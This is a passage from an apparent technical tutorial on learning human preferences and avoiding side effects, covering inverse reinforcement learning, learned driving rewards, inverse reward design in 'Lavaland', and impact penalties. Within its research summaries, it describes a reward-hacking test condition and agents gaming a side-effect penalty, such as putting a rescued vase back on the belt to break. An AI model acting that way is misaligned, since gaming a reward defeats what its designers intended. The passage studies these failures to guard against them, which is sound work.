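The GPS records contained about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, Ziebart and colleagues trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and destination.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, from road speeds | 72.4% | 43.1% |
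| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn Boltzmann model | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Cheapest route under the turn-by-turn model's weights | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum entropy model was significantly better on both measures, though the fastest route already accounted for most of what the drivers did. It beat the turn-by-turn model by a modest margin. The difference arises because the turn-by-turn model applies the Boltzmann formula separately at each junction, scoring a turn by the best route that follows it. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them begin with the same turn. The maximum entropy model gives all three the same probability, but the turn-by-turn model gives 25% to each of the two that share a first turn and 50% to the other, purely because of where the roads fork.

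In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues used the same kind of distribution over routes to infer a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. If the route so far would be a strange way to reach the east side of town, that is evidence that the driver is going somewhere else.

However, the model represents drivers' preferences only through its 22 counts, so it would treat a detour around a school as a preference for certain road types and turns.

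### An agent that counts on luck

Many actions have less certain outcomes than a driver's left turn, and the maximum entropy method needs a correction to handle them. Suppose the person can also squeeze past the vase in 4 steps, but half of all attempts break it, and a broken vase has a weight of −20. The squeeze is worth $-4-10=-14$ on average and the 6-step detour is worth −6, so a sensible person takes the detour.

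The 2008 method handled chance with an approximation. It multiplied the exponential of each trajectory's reward by the probability of the chance events along it. That gives:

| Trajectory | Score before rescaling | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Squeeze, vase survives | $0.5\,e^{-4}$ | 0.79 |
| Squeeze, vase breaks | $0.5\,e^{-24}$ | almost 0 |
| Detour | $e^{-6}$ | 0.21 |

According to this model, the person squeezes past 79% of the time and almost never breaks the vase, which is impossible when half the attempts fail. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) describes the result as an "overly optimistic agent". *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains the mistake using a shortcut with even odds of success or disaster. The model treats the person as able to choose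 the lucky outcome by giving up $\log 2$, or about 0.7 points, of reward.

As well as making a planner reckless, the error obscures how much a person cares about side effects. The formula gives the detour a probability of 0.12 if the person doesn't care at all about breaking the vase, and never more than 0.21 however much they care. So an agent that uses the formula would learn very little from seeing the person take the detour.

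*Maximum causal entropy*, which Ziebart introduced later, counts only the uncertainty in the person's own choices, given the state they are in when they make them:

$$H=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Ordinary entropy over trajectories also includes the randomness of the world, and so favours actions with unpredictable results. Maximising the causal version while matching the feature totals leads to the *soft Bellman equations*:

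$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]$$
$$V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$$
$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the value of taking an action and $V$ is the value of being in a state. Replacing the log of the sum with a maximum gives the ordinary Bellman equations, which reinforcement learning uses to find an optimal policy. The average over chance outcomes now comes before the exponential, so the bad half of the squeeze's outcomes gets its full weight. $Q$ is −14 for the squeeze and −6 for the detour, so the model gives the squeeze a probability of about 1 in 3,000. This person is then about eight times as likely to take the detour as someone who doesn't care about the vase. If every outcome is certain and there is no discounting, $V$ equals $\log Z$ and the two methods agree.

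The gradient has the same form when the reward is not linear. Gleave and Toyer show that the same procedure can train a neural network as the reward function by maximising the probability of the demonstrations. The feature-matching justification does not hold for a neural network, but they report that the method still seems to work well in practice.

### Two hundred million road segments

Fifteen years after the taxi study, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied these ideas to the world's roads. The road network had 200 million states, and the 110 million training routes came from people using the app's navigation over two weeks. The largest reward function had 360 million parameters, including one for every connection in the network, and training took 1.4 GPU-years.

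The team counted a predicted route as correct only if it matched the real one exactly. The existing baseline chose the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. It matched 42.8% of driving routes worldwide, and the learned reward matched 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. For mopeds and scooters, which the team tested only in nine metropolitan areas, the gain was about 24%.

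Maximum entropy was slow and sometimes unstable at this scale. When the cost of each road segment gets too close to zero, the number of long routes grows faster than their probabilities shrink, and the sum $Z$ becomes infinite. The team's own algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, applies the soft equations for a set number of steps and then assumes that the person takes the best route for the rest of the way. It reduces to maximum margin planning with no soft steps and to maximum entropy with unlimited soft steps. With ten steps, it gave the best routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. The team suggests that people may plan this way too, comparing many nearby options and approximating the rest.

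| Method, driving in nine metropolitan areas | Exact matches, linear reward | Exact matches, best reward tried |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | n/a |
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4% | 48.5% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Receding horizon inverse planning | 45.5% | 50.3% |

The choice of algorithm made less difference than the richness of the reward. In the last column, the new algorithm beats maximum entropy by 0.2 percentage points (p = 0.051), so its main advantage is speed. Nearly all of the gain from a richer reward came from giving each connection its own weight, so the designer no longer had to name every feature that might matter on a particular street.

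That freedom has a drawback, as one of the team's own examples shows. A road in Nottingham had a gate that was never closed, and the map wrongly marked the road as private property. Drivers used it anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which cancelled the penalty for private property. Here the reward corrected an error in the map, but the model would learn the same thing about a road that really was private if enough people ignored the sign. The routes alone don't show whether a label is mistaken or drivers are breaking a rule, and the team acknowledges that its policy will pick up some rewards that don't reflect what users really want.

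### A learned reward with a separate filter

A bad route recommendation usually delays a driver by a few minutes. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) used a learned reward for a riskier task, controlling a car's speed and braking in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip. They worked at Motional, a self-driving car company, and trained their system, DriveIRL, on about 556 hours of expert driving. They didn't rely on the reward alone to prevent collisions.

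DriveIRL plans in three stages. A hand-written generator proposes 50 to 150 trajectories, from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A safety filter removes the dangerous ones. A neural network then picks the one that looks most like what the expert would do. The network is trained with the maximum entropy formula, applied to this short list instead of all possible trajectories.

The filter keeps a trajectory only if the car could follow it for one second, then brake firmly, and still stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle ahead, even if the other vehicles braked hard. In simulation, the filter reduced collisions from 0.3% of scenarios to 0.1% and tailgating from 1.7% to 0.6%, with slightly less comfort and progress. The drives on the Strip were too short to show much. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles, and the safety driver had to correct undesired behaviour twice.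 With the filter, it drove 6.9 miles, and the driver took over only where the rules of the test required it.

During training, the system also depended on its designers' knowledge of collisions. The simulated collision rate rose from 0.1% to 5.5% when Phan-Minh and colleagues removed the feature measuring time to collision, and to 3.6% when they didn't exclude possibly unsafe proposals before choosing the training target, which was the proposed trajectory closest to the expert's.

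Three years later, the same company ran a larger road test. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced the simple generator with a tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones. The planner then uses the learned reward to choose among 100 candidates. They tested four planners over more than 500 miles of public roads in Las Vegas and in 134 simulated cases where another car abruptly cut in.

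| Planner | Miles on the road | Miles per safety takeover | Collisions per simulated cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward (DriveIRL) | 64.3 | 1.43 | 0.34 |
| Learned reward with safety filter | 87.9 | 6.76 | 0.16 |
| Tree search | 115.8 | 7.68 | 0.31 |
| Tree search with learned reward (TreeIRL) | 268.4 | 17.89 | 0.19 |

Adding the filter reduced takeovers by a factor of almost five, but it also made the car brake too hard and drive too slowly. Takeovers depend on the safety driver's judgement, and later simulations showed that many of them had not prevented a collision. The simulated cut-ins are a less subjective test, and in them the filter halved the collisions. Across all 7,051 simulated scenarios, however, each of these four planners had a collision rate of about 1%, so the difference would not have been visible in an average over ordinary driving.

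The gradient explains why a learned reward is weakest on collisions. The model learns about collisions from a scene only if some of the candidate trajectories would cause one. Otherwise the expert and the model both have zero collisions, so the gradient for the collision weight is zero. Thousands of hours on an open road can leave that weight unchanged. Tomov and colleagues' simulated scenarios came from logs of expert driving, and only 2% were challenging cut-ins. As Gleave and Toyer point out, rewards that fit the same demonstrations may differ only in states that the expert never visited, and a good driver stays well away from the states that matter most for safety.

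It therefore seems unwise to rely on a reward learned from ordinary demonstrations to prevent a rare, serious harm. Such a reward is better suited to trade-offs people often make, like how gently to brake. TreeIRL roughly follows this division, with a hand-written collision penalty in its tree search and a learned reward that mainly handles comfort, though the table suggests that the learned reward improved safety too.

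The filter and the hand-written penalty still cover only the harms that somebody thought of. DriveIRL's filter would accept a trajectory that drove through a puddle and soaked a cyclist. If the experts had never encountered a puddle next to a cyclist, the learned reward would have no basis for penalising that trajectory either.

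## A robot and unforeseen lava: Bayesian inference and cautious planning

A learned weight of zero on puddles can mean that people don't mind them, or that the data never included one. An agent with a single estimate of the reward function can't distinguish these cases. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) instead uses a *posterior*, a probability for each candidate reward function given the evidence. When likely candidates give a feature different weights, the agent can detect that it is uncertain about what people want.

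### A probability for every reward

The calculation is the one from the vase detour, applied to whole reward functions. The agent watches a person take action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, for a series of states. It assumes that the person is trying to maximise their total reward and follows a fixed policy. If $O$ stands for the observations and $P(R)$ for the prior, then

$$P(R\mid O)\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_i\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s_i,a_i,R)\big)}{\sum_a\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s_i,a,R)\big)}$$

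Here $Q^*(s,a,R)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ and acting optimally from then on, as in the turn-by-turn taxi model.

The designer uses the prior to encode any knowledge that does not come from the demonstrations. A uniform prior gives equal probability to all rewards within some range, and a Laplace prior favours rewards that are close to zero in most states. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's linear programme returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, if the person's policy is optimal and fully known. The two tie-breakers in the example of the hall and the kitchen therefore acted as a prior.

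The posterior is too complicated to write out, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, draws samples from it:

1. Start with a random reward function and find its best policy.
2. Pick a slightly different reward function at random.
3. Check whether the current policy is still the best one. If it isn't, update it, which usually takes only a few steps.
4. Move to the new reward function if it is more probable than the old one. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
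5. Go back to step 2, recording the reward functions visited on the way.

In the long run, the walk visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the average of the sampled reward functions was closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's estimate, and it led to better policies. The demonstrators in these tests were simulated agents that had not quite learned the best policy or that planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

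Ramachandran and Amir also proved that an agent minimises its expected loss by planning with the average of the posterior as if it were the true reward. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so averaging its value over the candidate rewards is the same as computing its value under the average reward. This is convenient for an apprentice, which needs only one reward function in the end. But it matters for side effects, because an agent can compute a full distribution over rewards and then ignore how far the candidates disagree.

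### A reward written for grass and dirt

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied Bayesian inference to a different kind of evidence, a reward function that somebody has written. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works on maps of grass and dirt, but the robot later meets lava, which she had not thought about.

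What Alice wrote is a *proxy reward*, as opposed to what she wants. The central assumption is that a designer is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that it produces good behaviour, by the designer's own standards, *in the environment they had in mind*. Let $w^*$ be the weights Alice really has and $\tilde w$ the ones she wrote. Let $\tilde f$ be the average feature totals that the robot collects on the training map when it follows the proxy. Then

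$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,w^*\!\cdot\tilde f\,\big)$$

This is Boltzmann rationality again, with writing a reward function as the choice and $\beta$ as a measure of how good Alice is at it. Bayes' rule turns it round:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde f\,)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w),\qquad \tilde Z(w)=\int\exp(\beta\,w\cdot f_v)\,dv$$

where $f_v$ is the list of feature totals that the robot would collect on the training map under some other proxy $v$.

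No route on the training map touches lava, so the lava entry is zero in $\tilde f$ and in every $f_v$. The candidate's lava weight therefore drops out of both the numerator and $\tilde Z$. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight equals its prior, and the zero that Alice implicitly wrote has no effect on it. The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017) explained that the robot considers a reward that avoids lava as likely as one that ignores it or seeks it out.

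This also means the robot's beliefs about lava depend entirely on the prior. A reviewer for NIPS 2017, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, asked what to do about the prior and guessed that there would be no universal answer.

The constant $\tilde Z(w)$ is the hard part of the calculation. Without it, the formula would favour candidates that give a high score to everything, because they also give a high score to what the robot did. Computing it means solving a planning problem for every proxy that Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of proxies. The other replaces the possible proxies with the possible routes $\tau$ on the training map:

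$$\hat P(w\mid\tilde w)\;\propto\;\left[\frac{\exp(w\cdot\tilde f\,)}{\sum_\tau\exp(w\cdot f(\tau))}\right]^{\beta}P(w)$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that the maximum entropy method assigns to one demonstration with feature totals $\tilde f$. So the robot works out what the proxy would make it do on the training map, treats that behaviour as $\beta$ demonstrations by Alice, and runs maximum entropy IRL on them. It uses a larger $\beta$ if it thinks Alice is better at designing rewards.

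Hadfield-Menell (2021) argues in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that people often can't provide demonstrations themselves, which is a reason to ask Alice for a proxy even though it ends up as demonstrations anyway. For example, nobody can directly control the motors of a robot arm with seven joints, but a person can write down what the arm should achieve and let a planner find the movements.

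### Planning for the worst candidate

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10. It loses 1 point for each step. The short route takes 4 steps and crosses one cell of lava, and the route around the lava takes 6 steps.

| Lava weight | Through the lava | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −6 |
| 0 | −4 | −6 |
| +10 | +6 | −6 |
| Average | −4 | −6 |
| Worst case | −14 | −6 |

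A robot that maximises average reward crosses the lava to save two steps, as it would have if it had taken Alice's zero literally, so accounting for its uncertainty doesn't change its plan. A robot that compares plans by their worst cases goes around the lava. This is *risk-averse planning*, which chooses a plan that does acceptably even under unfavourable candidates.

The protection depends on how low the worst candidate in the prior is. If that candidate were −1, the short way would score −5 at worst and the robot would cross. The robot would also cross with the original candidates if the way round took 15 steps.

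If the lava were replaced with gold that Alice would love the robot to collect, the robot would avoid it too. Gold was not on the training map either, so the robot would have the same three candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede this, with "a giant pot of gold" as their example. The planner avoids what is unfamiliar, whether or not it is harmful. On a lawn with one patch of lava, the unfamiliar and the harmful are nearly the same, but in a home where every room contains something new, a robot like this might hardly move.

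It also does not protect against harms that were present in training. If a vase stood on the training map, and Alice failed to notice that her proxy made the robot break it, the robot would infer that she approved of the breakage.

The robot can take the worst case over a whole route or separately at each step. Suppose a route crosses one cell of lava and one of ice. One candidate gives them −10 and +10, and the other gives them +10 and −10. The two cells add up to 0 under both candidates, but taking the worst case at each step counts each cell as −10. The step-by-step version is more pessimistic, but it was much more reliable in tests. This is because the robot has only a limited sample of candidates, and the whole-route version works only if a single candidate in the sample gives a bad weight to every unfamiliar terrain.

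Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because only differences in reward affect behaviour. Suppose that route A beats route B by 3 points under one candidate reward function, and B beats A by 1 under another. If B is set to zero under both, the worst score for A is −1, so the planner picks B. If A is set to zero instead, the worst score for B is −3, so the planner picks A. Changing which route is set to zero doesn't change the preferences under either candidate, so the training evidence can't determine where zero should be.

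The remedy is to subtract a reference score $c_i$ from each candidate $w_i$ before comparing them:

$$\max_\tau\;\min_i\;\big[\,w_i\cdot f(\tau)-c_i\,\big]$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three references. With the starting state as the reference, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. With the typical features of the training map, it falls back on something like its behaviour there. This resembles Syed and Schapire's game, which measures an agent against the demonstrator. The third method subtracts the log of the maximum entropy constant, which compares a route with all the others available. The second reference worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

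### Lavaland

The experiments used grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. In two of the four conditions, the robot had ready-made indicators of the terrain. In the other two, it received only 50 numbers per cell, drawn from a different distribution for each terrain. The proxy reward in those two conditions was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

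| Condition | What the proxy is based on | How the literal robot goes wrong | Robot with the posterior and worst-case planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect | One indicator per terrain, including lava | Nothing deters it from crossing lava | Avoids the lava |
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the reward) | Two sensors that always agree in training | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other | Enters the lava less often and prefers a target on which both sensors agree |
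| Raw observations | A linear formula fitted to examples of the three known terrains | The formula gives lava an arbitrary score | Does about as well as with indicators |
| Classifier | The output of a classifier trained on the three known terrains | The classifier can mistake lava for the target | Does much worse, as does the literal robot |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. They plotted the results as bars and gave no exact figures in the text. The scale goes up to 40% for the first two conditions and 80% for the other two.

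The raw-observation condition is the most important one for side effects, because nobody had defined a feature for lava. Suppose that one of the 50 numbers measured heat, and that dirt, grass and targets were all equally cool. The weight on heat would make no difference to behaviour on the training map, so the posterior would contain some candidates that reward heat and others that penalise it. Because lava is hot, some candidates would penalise crossing it, and the worst-case planner would therefore avoid it. The designer no longer has to think of each harm, as long as the sensors register that something is different.

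The classifier removes that information because it must label every cell as dirt, grass or target. Once it has labelled a lava cell as a target, little uncertainty remains in the later inference. The form of the reward also matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward could represent what Alice wants. A penalty on red, for example, would also apply to brown dirt.

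The results for the first two conditions make the method look slightly better than it is, because the team chose its planner by comparing six versions on those same conditions. The proxies also came from the experimenters. Another NIPS reviewer called the test problems toy examples and wanted a realistic one with a reward supplied by a person.

Hadfield-Menell later reported two studies in which people did supply the rewards. Participants set the weights with sliders, either once for several environments together or separately for each one. In the second case, the posterior multiplies the evidence from the $N$ separate proxies:

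$$P(w\mid\tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_N)\;\propto\;P(w)\prod_{n=1}^{N}P(\tilde w_n\mid w,\text{environment }n)$$

A person can then ignore grass on a map without any, and the robot will not take that as indifference to grass.

In the first study, 30 people designed rewards for five grid maps. Designing them separately took less time and led to better behaviour on 100 new maps, and people rated it much easier (5.5 against 2.4 out of 7). A second study, with 60 people and a simulated arm moving near a person, a table and a vase, gave similar results. However, participants were reproducing a route shown on the screen, so the studies measured how well people can express a goal they have been given, not how often they forget something they care about. The robot also planned with the average of the posterior, so the studies didn't test worst-case planning.

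### Asking the designer

A robot that hesitates equally over lava and gold could ask its designer which one it has found. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be "key to addressing misspecified objectives". *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that asks them.

They illustrate the problem with a program that buys plane tickets. Alice would pay $5 more to avoid a stop and $3 more to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the best flight in her training set, a $7 non-stop, but never adds a penalty for overnight flights because the program never picked one by mistake. Inverse reward design can't infer the missing penalty, because it learns from her final reward only that the $7 flight is best.

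The active version offers Alice a choice between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but her choice of the second shows that she minds flying overnight, which she couldn't have shown by picking the best option.

The system picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

$$H[\text{answer}]-\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[H[\text{answer}\mid R]\big]$$

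The first term is large when the system can't predict the answer. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if it knew Alice's true reward, so the system doesn't waste questions on choices she would make almost at random. In another kind of question, the system fixes most of the weights and asks Alice to set the remaining one or few, for example with sliders.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this with a simulated designer on choices among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a grid with 20 hot or cold objects. As few as five small questions, even chosen at random, led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Well-chosen questions did substantially better than random ones and often identified the true reward exactly. The questions could also be simpler than the true reward. By asking only about linear rewards, the system inferred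 a reward with hundreds of interactions between features, because it learned from the behaviour each option produced.

This approach does not help with lava because, as Mindermann and colleagues admit, no question asked in a training environment can reveal the weight of a feature absent from it. The system could construct a question about overnight flights because the training set contained them. They suggested designing the environments as well as the questions. Villin (2024) presented a way to do this for IRL. The method picks the environment where even the best policy under the current beliefs would have the largest expected shortfall, and the expert gives a demonstration there. It can choose only from the environments it has been given, so somebody still has to include one with lava.

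Another option is to generate imaginary behaviour, including unsafe states, and have a person score it before the agent acts in the world, as in DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*. But the generator learns from random or safe trajectories, so although it may well produce a new way of hitting a known obstacle, it is less likely to produce a kind of terrain that was not in its data.

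Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, moved the robot's questions to deployment. The robot collects the environments it encounters into a batch, asks a person which of several reward functions works best in each one, updates its posterior and starts the next batch. Until the person has answered, it plans cautiously, using either the worst case for each state or the average reward minus a penalty for disagreement among the candidates. On 12-by-12 grids, the method adapted quickly to features that first appeared in later batches, and Liampas reports that it beat the earlier methods on efficiency and accuracy.

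This combination makes the pot of gold less of a problem, because the robot avoids the gold at first, then asks about it, and can collect it once the person has answered. But it makes more work for the person, who must answer for every environment in the batch. The robot also still relies on caution alone the first time it meets lava.

### Mud in a simulated village

Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, applied the idea to something closer to a real robot, a detailed simulation of a wheeled ground robot in a village with asphalt, grass and mud. A person first drove it almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud. In the tests, there was mud along the way.

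Since mud never appeared in the demonstrations, maximum entropy IRL left its weight at zero. Grass received −0.30, so the robot preferred mud to grass. The Bayesian versions used 64 candidate reward functions, in which each terrain had a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1. One version started from a uniform prior and the other from an informed prior, which can encode a known preference among terrains.

| Method | Share of route in mud, three tests | Average path length, three tests |
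|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy IRL | 31%, 17%, 90% | 327, 267, 465 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 21%, 0%, 0% | 336, 436, 455 |
| Bayesian, informed prior | 6%, 0%, 0% | 343, 431, 493 |

These are averages over five runs. The Bayesian robots spent much less time in mud, and avoiding it made their route far longer only in the second test.

However, the robot seems to have avoided mud because the average weights for mud were negative, not because it was cautious about the unknown. Ellis and colleagues used a rule that gives a terrain the lowest possible weight if uncertainty about it reaches 0.99, on a scale where 1 means no information, and its average weight otherwise. The uncertainty about mud was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one. By these figures, mud never got the lowest weight, and the robot planned with averages, which should not protect it from unknown terrain.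 That the averages were negative depends heavily on the choice of possible weights. The four possible weights average −0.5, so the robot would have given a negative weight to any terrain it knew nothing about.

A stricter threshold of 0.95 would have triggered the rule, but the uniform version would then have given both grass and mud a weight of −2, so the robot would have had no reason to prefer grass to mud.

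*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes hand-written rewards in robotics and games as laborious to write, hard to tune and often misaligned with what the designer intended. Language models can now write the reward code from a description of the task, and existing systems typically refine it using coarse signals such as success rates. Inverse reward design could treat this code as evidence too, since the system selects it for how well it works in training. But code selected for its success rate is evidence only about what the success measure includes, and that measure may not include whether the vase gets broken.

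## A room with an unbroken vase: reading preferences from the state of the world

A vase that has survived for years in a busy room is evidence about what the people who live there care about, even if nobody has demonstrated anything or written a reward that mentions vases. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) builds a method on this observation. A robot sees the room only as it is when the robot arrives, and infers what Alice, who lives there, probably cared about without ever seeing a person act.

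Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) explain in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* that an unbroken vase is evidence of Alice's preferences because keeping it whole takes some care, and she would take that care under only a few of the reward functions she might have. Dust settles on the vase under nearly all of them, so a dusty vase is no sign that she likes dust.

### Every past that fits

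The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), assumes that Alice acted for $n$ steps before the robot arrived and that she follows the maximum causal entropy model from the taxi case. The probability of the observed state $s_0$ is then a sum over every past that ends in it:

$$p(s_0\mid w)=\sum_{s_{-n},a_{-n},\dots,a_{-1}}p(s_{-n})\prod_{t=-n}^{-1}\pi_w(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

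Here $w$ stands for Alice's reward weights and $\pi_w$ for the policy they imply.

In the earlier detour example, one crossing leaves the vase whole with probability 0.12 if Alice doesn't care about it and 0.95 if she does. If she has crossed three times, choosing independently each time, the probabilities fall to 0.002 and 0.86. The intact vase is then evidence that she cares, by a ratio of about 500 to 1, even though the robot saw none of the crossings.

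RLSP looks for the weights that make the observed state most probable, with a prior that keeps them small. It climbs the gradient

$$\nabla\log p(s_0\mid w)=\sum_{\tau}p(\tau\mid s_0,w)\,\nabla\log p(\tau\mid w)$$

where $\tau$ runs over the pasts that end in $s_0$. For each one, the algorithm computes the gradient that maximum causal entropy IRL would use if that past were a recorded demonstration. It then averages these gradients, giving each past a weight equal to its probability given the observed state and the current guess at the reward.

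For example, suppose Alice either crossed the room once or was on the far side all along, with even prior odds, and the current weight on a broken vase is 0. If she crossed, she must have taken the detour, because the vase is intact, and the gradient for the vase is −0.88, as in the taxi method's version of this example. If she didn't cross, she made no choice, and the gradient is 0. If Alice didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it while crossing, so the robot gives the crossing a probability of only 0.107. The average gradient, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.107 × (−0.88), or about −0.09. As the vase's weight falls, the crossing becomes a more plausible explanation of the intact vase, and its probability rises towards a half.

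RLSP sweeps backwards and forwards through the states, much as the taxi method did, so it doesn't have to list each possible past. But it still has to visit every possible state of the room, which restricts it to very small worlds.

### Adding the task

A robot that followed only the inferred reward would usually do nothing. By assumption, Alice was working towards the observed state, so the inferred reward tends to rank that state above all others. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in his doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*.

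The robot therefore adds the reward for the task it has been set, $w_{\text{spec}}$:

$$w_{\text{final}}=w_{\text{Alice}}+\lambda\,w_{\text{spec}}$$

The two parts will often conflict. If Alice's room is a mess because she is busy, the inferred reward gives no incentive to tidy it, but her instruction may. The number $\lambda$ determines how such conflicts are resolved, and Shah and colleagues tuned it for each experiment. A real home would have no known true reward to check the setting against.

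They also tried a more Bayesian-looking alternative, in which the prior for Alice's weights centres on the task reward. It performed about as well, but they point out that its premise is wrong. People give a robot a task because they want something to change, so the task reward should differ predictably from the reward that led to the present state.

### Penalising change itself

The main rival to this method is the impact penalty, which discourages changes whether or not anybody minds them. In general form, the agent receives

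$$R(s_t,a_t)-\eta\,d(s_{t+1},b_{t+1})$$

where $b$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from it, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable $\eta$, an agent will break eggs to make an omelette but won't break a vase to save two steps.

The obvious baseline is the starting state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2018) tested it in a grid version of a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish was moving towards a hungry customer, and the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change. Agents with this baseline and a sufficiently sensitive measure of change took the dish off the belt.

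Comparing the actual state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing solves that problem but creates another. In a second grid, the agent's task was to take a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With this baseline, many versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, because it would have broken if they had done nothing. Resetting the baseline at every step, to what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step, removed both kinds of behaviour.

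*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) identifies a flaw in the stepwise version too. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close it.

As the measure of change, the 2018 paper proposed *relative reachability*. Let $\rho(x,s)$ be how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $s$. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

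$$d(s_t,b_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(\rho(b_t,s)-\rho(s_t,s),\,0\big)$$

An agent that breaks one vase can no longer reach the half of all states in which that vase is whole, so the penalty is 0.5. This improves on checking only whether the agent can still return to the baseline, which penalises one broken vase as much as a hundred. But the penalty added by each further vase shrinks quickly. Breaking a second leaves a quarter of the states within reach and raises the penalty to 0.75. After ten, it is 0.999, and an eleventh adds almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggested weighting states differently, perhaps with weights learned from people, which would bring human preferences back in.

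### Six tests on a grid

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with a penalty on any change in the features and with relative reachability, using inaction as the baseline. In these tests, they gave RLSP the exact initial state of the room, including Alice's position.

| Test | Task reward alone | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
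| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the room with the vase, the task reward is only for reaching a purple door, and the shortest path to it runs through the vase. Both penalties deter the robot from breaking the vase, because doing so changes a feature and can't be reversed. RLSP learns a negative weight for broken vases. It also learns a small positive weight for carpets, but only because most routes to Alice's door happened to cross one.

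The toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. Its position changes constantly, so the robot penalised for changed features breaks the train at once to keep it in place. Relative reachability penalises breaking the train because the damage is irreversible, so the robot leaves it alone. RLSP gives no weight to the train's position, which would have changed whatever Alice wanted, but gives a negative weight to breaking the train.

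The apple test has no task reward. Alice started with an empty basket, and the robot finds two apples in it. Because apples don't get into baskets by themselves, RLSP infers that she wants them there and continues picking them. The penalties can only discourage change, so a robot using either one picks nothing.

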